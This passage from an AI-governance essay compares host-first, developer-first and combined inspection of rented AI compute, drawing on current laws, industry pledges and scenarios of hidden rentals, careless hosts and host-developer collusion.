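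Host-first inspection also depends on hosts behaving well, even though they earn more when their customers grow. Heim and colleagues therefore want governments to regulate the hosts too, with spot checks, a registry of chip sales and possibly licenses. For privacy, they suggest that hosts keep most records to themselves and report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect ordinary customers, but it would leave the first judgment about D to a company that D pays.

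Even a perfect host could not explain the purpose of its tenant's work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, deals with this by setting separate rules for training and research. It would limit the size of training runs through FLOP thresholds, with chip tracking and checks on how the chips are used. For dangerous research, it relies on legal prohibitions and a mix of other checks, since a small experiment may produce an important discovery with few chips.

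### Starting with the developer

Only the developer knows which model it trained, on what data and why. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes to use that knowledge through "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and compute readings, but not change them. They could also question employees, visit data centers, and use AI agents to search the files for possible violations. The article argues that this would need little new technology, because AI companies already log their experiments and most record employees' screens and keystrokes.

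Inspectors at the developer could open the record of a training job, read the code that started it, see which datasets it used and ask the engineer about its purpose. Inspectors at the host could do none of this. Inspectors at the developer could therefore enforce much more detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, or a limit on how long an AI agent may work without supervision. They could also measure how much a model improves during post-training, the further training that gives a finished base model new skills.

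Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives a reason for rules of this kind. If a government only delays large training runs, a company can keep improving its algorithms and save the results for later. Progress might then jump when the run starts, and a foreign rival could steal the improvements before then. Slowing this research requires a verifier to know how much compute the company uses for it, which a host's records cannot show. Lifland holds these views with medium confidence.

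Lifland also explains why inspecting the developer alone is not enough. Auditors have to check that the compute they can see is used as the company says, and that the company has no hidden compute. Reading D's job logs helps with the first. For the second, AI Frontiers proposes comparing chip producers' sales records with the compute that visible projects declare, then checking satellite images and electricity use. Someone would still have to trace the chips from the producer to B's hall and on to D.

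The obvious objection to whole-lab inspection is that it would expose the company's secrets to a rival country. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are already easy to steal, because employees change jobs, spies can bribe or coerce staff, and hackers can break into the companies' systems. But theft seems to be the smaller threat, because a thief gets some of the secrets, at some risk, while an inspector with lawful access to everything could take them all. The company can also improve its defenses against theft but would have to keep giving inspectors access. A domestic auditor bound to secrecy would pose a much smaller risk.

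AI Frontiers supports its case with the example of American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. That precedent supports the host-first approach at least as well, because warheads, like chips, are objects that inspectors can count at a known site without learning how they work.

### Developer-directed laws and pledges

Governments have so far placed most of their rules for frontier AI on developers. The EU's AI Act requires the company that provides a general-purpose model to document how much compute it used for training. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request that documentation, evaluate the model and demand changes. Its evaluators can access the model through an online interface and, if necessary, inspect its source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million,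 whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore question D about a training run, but the Act's provisions on models do not require A or B to hand over their allocation records.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, also applies to developers. Large ones have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that they also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a large developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. The state's Attorney General enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every half hour in the first half of 2026. Unless the violations are numerous, a company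 is more likely to fear the publicity than the fine.

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers that bought enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down their access. Its successor, SB 53, left out these requirements. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written before SB 53 became law, describes both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as applying only to large developers of frontier models. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is also directed at developers.

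The US federal government has taken a similar approach. According to PPC Land, an order that President Trump signed in June 2026 provides for a 30-day government review of frontier models before release, after industry objected to a 90-day review in an earlier draft. Reviewers can test a finished model that D submits, but they would have more trouble finding out whether D trained a second one that it never submitted.

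On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it as well.
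- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Google rents chips to Anthropic, and Nvidia makes most of the chips in the rented data halls, but the accord gives neither company a duty to help check another developer's work. It is also weak as law. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and does not identify the auditors. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a generally favorable article from the Cato Institute, notes that the companies choose their own auditors and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks its public promise.

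A former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States is more critical. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the official notes that the signers only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use the firmer "will" when promising to meet regularly about standards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* reports that Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Such a board might give the accord some supervision.

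Evaluators embedded in a company would examine it more closely than an occasional audit would. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could see how a company trains and tests its models, but what they could see of its rented compute would depend on their terms of access. If D gave them access to its job scheduler but not to its records of payments to suppliers, they could work there for a year without learning of reseller E.

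These laws and pledges are good evidence that governments can regulate developers, and that developers will accept some outside scrutiny. They provide little evidence about detection, because none has yet faced a known attempt to hide a large amount of compute. Lawmakers may also have chosen developers simply because the developer's name is on the model and the public blames it when something goes wrong.

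### Requiring records from both

The case for a combined system is that neither company can lie successfully without knowing what the other will report. The gain can be large. Suppose an inspection of the host and an inspection of the developer each have a 60% chance of catching a deception. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84%

But if the two companies coordinate their stories, the failures are no longer independent. In the worst case, a deception that gets past one inspection also gets past the other, and the chance stays at 60%.

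Inspecting both companies costs more than inspecting one. Both have to preserve records, agree on definitions and pay staff to explain differences, most of which will be innocent. More people also handle sensitive information. An authority could limit that exposure by using two separate audit teams. One would see host B's customer list and power readings but not developer D's code, and the other would see D's job logs but not the names of B's other tenants. The teams would exchange only the chip-hours for each site and period, and would investigate further where the totals disagreed.

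Inspecting both the developer and the host would be hardest to justify when the host is small. A company with 500 chips might spend a good part of its profit on compliance, even though its customers could not train a frontier model there in a reasonable time. The authority could exempt such hosts from regular reconciliation but still count their chips occasionally, to keep developers from assembling a large cluster from exempt hosts.

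This choice also depends on the state of the technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes pessimistic assumptions about the technical and political obstacles, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would install special verification hardware at the sites. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, judged in December 2026 that the tools were not ready. Without them, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

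The approach in AI Frontiers needs no new tools, but it lets inspectors see the companies' secrets. So the disagreement is partly about what a government would give up. A government willing to let inspectors read everything can start with developers now, but one that wants to protect secrets while the data centers keep running needs better instruments at the hosts or must accept less certainty.

### An honest developer with a careless host

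Suppose D returns 2,000 chips to B on June 10, but B's allocation map still lists them under D at the end of the month. The map then includes 960,000 chip-hours that D did not use, enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization. If D pays a fixed monthly sum, the mistake will not show up on the invoice.

If inspectors started with B, they might question D about a workload that never existed. D would then have to prove that it was not using the machines, which would be hard if it had deleted its login records. Inspectors who started with D would find accurate logs and clear it, but they would not learn that B had lost track of 2,000 chips, which another customer might be using. With records from both, inspectors would see the difference in the June comparison and could look for the date when D's last job on those machines ended.

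A careless host might also have deleted its power readings before the inspectors asked for them. The developer's job logs would then be the better source, although nobody could check them against an independent record of what the machines did.

### A developer that hides outside rentals

If D secretly rents 5,000 chips from another domestic host, inspectors can detect this most easily by starting with the hosts, because that host lists D as a customer and D cannot remove the entry. An inspector who starts with D sees a ledger that balances and has to find the missing contract some other way.

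The rental through E is harder for any inspector to detect, and one who starts with the host finds D only if E has to name its own customers. An inspector at D could look for the payments. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 7.2 million chip-hours would cost about $14 million a month, which should be visible in D's accounts. Logins and file transfers between D and the foreign site might also reveal the rental. An inspector with the broad access that AI Frontiers proposes has a fair chance of noticing one of these signs, but an auditor who receives only D's list of jobs does not.

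D could have an affiliate pay E, and keep the project within a small team. Dean and Larsen warn that even a company's leaders might not know about an internal conspiracy of this kind, so a chief executive's signature would not rule it out, even if given honestly. A combined system would help most if the authority also required E to report. The authority could then search the customer files of every host and reseller for D, its affiliates and its data suppliers.

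### A host and a developer that collude

Comparing the developer's and host's records reveals little if both companies have agreed on a false story, so inspectors need outside evidence, such as landlord C's electricity meter, the chip maker's sales records or an employee's account. On-site tests can also show that the story is false, for example by finding a training run on machines that both companies say are idle.

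Heim and colleagues think the incentive to collude is unusually strong where the host and the developer are the same company or close partners, because both profit from faster AI development. Three of the five large developers, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, mainly use affiliated companies' machines. Epoch AI estimates that these three had about half of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025. For that half, a combined system would compare two sets of records under one management.

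Heim and colleagues suggest more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules that keep hosts sufficiently independent of their customers. They also mention using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but its ban on silencing employees applies to frontier developers, so it may not protect a technician at B who noticed that supposedly idle racks were hot.

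### A developer and a host in different countries

The chemical treaty gives responsibility to the government of the country where the plant stands, whoever owns the product. Applied to rented chips, the same principle would make the host's government responsible for letting inspectors in and counting the machines. That government could not explain the purpose of the work, because the people and logs needed to do so are in another country. A workable agreement would also need to require the developer's government to make the developer produce its records. If the developer were a subsidiary, the agreement could go by the country of its ultimate parent, as the US rule on renting chips abroad does.

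That division works when both governments have joined. If only D's government has joined, inspectors cannot enter the site behind E, so host-first inspection gives them only whatever traffic A and B recorded. Developer-first inspection still gives them D's own records, but D is the party under suspicion. The authority could instead assume that the foreign chips ran at full speed and leave D to prove otherwise.

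The opposite case favors inspecting the host. Suppose a foreign developer whose government has not joined the agreement rents 30,000 chips from A. Inspectors cannot visit the developer's offices, and it may ignore their letters. They can still count the chips, identify the account, and examine power and network readings. A could also require the tenant to allow replay or explain the workload as a condition of the rental. If the tenant refused, A could end the service, which would be more effective than fining a company with no assets in the country.

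A state that hosts many foreign tenants might object to this arrangement. Malaysia, for example, would have to police companies whose headquarters it cannot search, and risk losing them to a neighbor with looser rules. Its tenants might also fear that inspectors would pass their secrets to a rival government. Heim and colleagues take this fear seriously. They cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires citizens and companies to assist state intelligence work when directed, and a 2022 case in which the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to open more than 42,000 accounts.

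As a partial solution, the host state could guarantee access to the building, an accurate chip count and the preservation of records, without vouching for the tenant's code. Heim and colleagues also suggest that hosts report on a foreign customer to the customer's own government, if that government is an ally and shares some information in return. Malaysia, for example, would not have to judge a Japanese developer's work, and the developer's data would go to the authorities that already regulate it. This would work poorly as a check on a tenant whose own government was helping it cheat, because the report would warn that government.

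Competition between host states is harder to solve. Heim and colleagues expect some to offer light oversight to attract investment, much as Ireland used low corporate taxes. They describe an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering, and a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with adequate oversight. Unlike inspections alone, membership in the club would secure a host state's supply of chips. But the club would work only while the United States and its allies controlled the manufacture of those chips, and Heim and colleagues warn that it could damage the American chip industry.

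### Which system detects what, and who answers for a refusal

The table assumes that each authority can use only the records and sites its system covers, plus the follow-up questions those records justify.

| Case | Host first | Developer first | Both | Who answers for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest developer, careless host | Finds the error if inspectors test machines, but may suspect D first | Clears D but misses the host's error | Finds the error and roughly when it began | The host, for missing records |
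| Developer hides a direct rental | Finds it in the host's customer list | Finds it only through payments, messages or files | Finds it | The host for its customer list, D for its contracts |
| Developer hides a rental through a reseller | Finds it only if the reseller has to name its customers | Finds it only through payments, messages or files | Finds it if either trail leads to the reseller | The reseller for its customer list, D for its contracts |
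| Host and developer collude | May find it through on-site tests, meters or sales records | May find it through staff or stray files | May find it in either way, but not by comparing the two companies' records | Each company for its own records |
| Foreign host outside the agreement | Cannot enter the site | Sees D's records but cannot check them at the site | Sees D's records and the traffic at its other hosts | D, since the authority cannot compel the host |
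| Foreign developer outside the agreement | Finds the chips and the account, but not the purpose of the work | Has no access | Same as host first | The host, which can end the service |

Identifying which company is responsible for a refusal matters most when both are inspected, because each could blame the other. B might say that it cannot test a server until D pauses its work, while D says that B never asked. A written request to both, with a deadline for each, would show which company caused the delay. B should not be penalized for a refusal that only D could reverse, provided B has preserved its records and offered the access it controls.

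Hosts such as Google compete with the developers they serve. If a host could suspend a developer because the host itself had found that the developer refused an inspection, it could damage a competitor in the middle of a training run. The authority should decide whether to suspend a developer, after hearing from it, and the host should only carry out the decision. Heim and colleagues similarly want clear rules on when a developer may lose access to compute, with a process for appeals. During an appeal, the authority could let the developer keep running its existing services for customers and stop only the disputed training run, if the developer's records were good enough to tell them apart.
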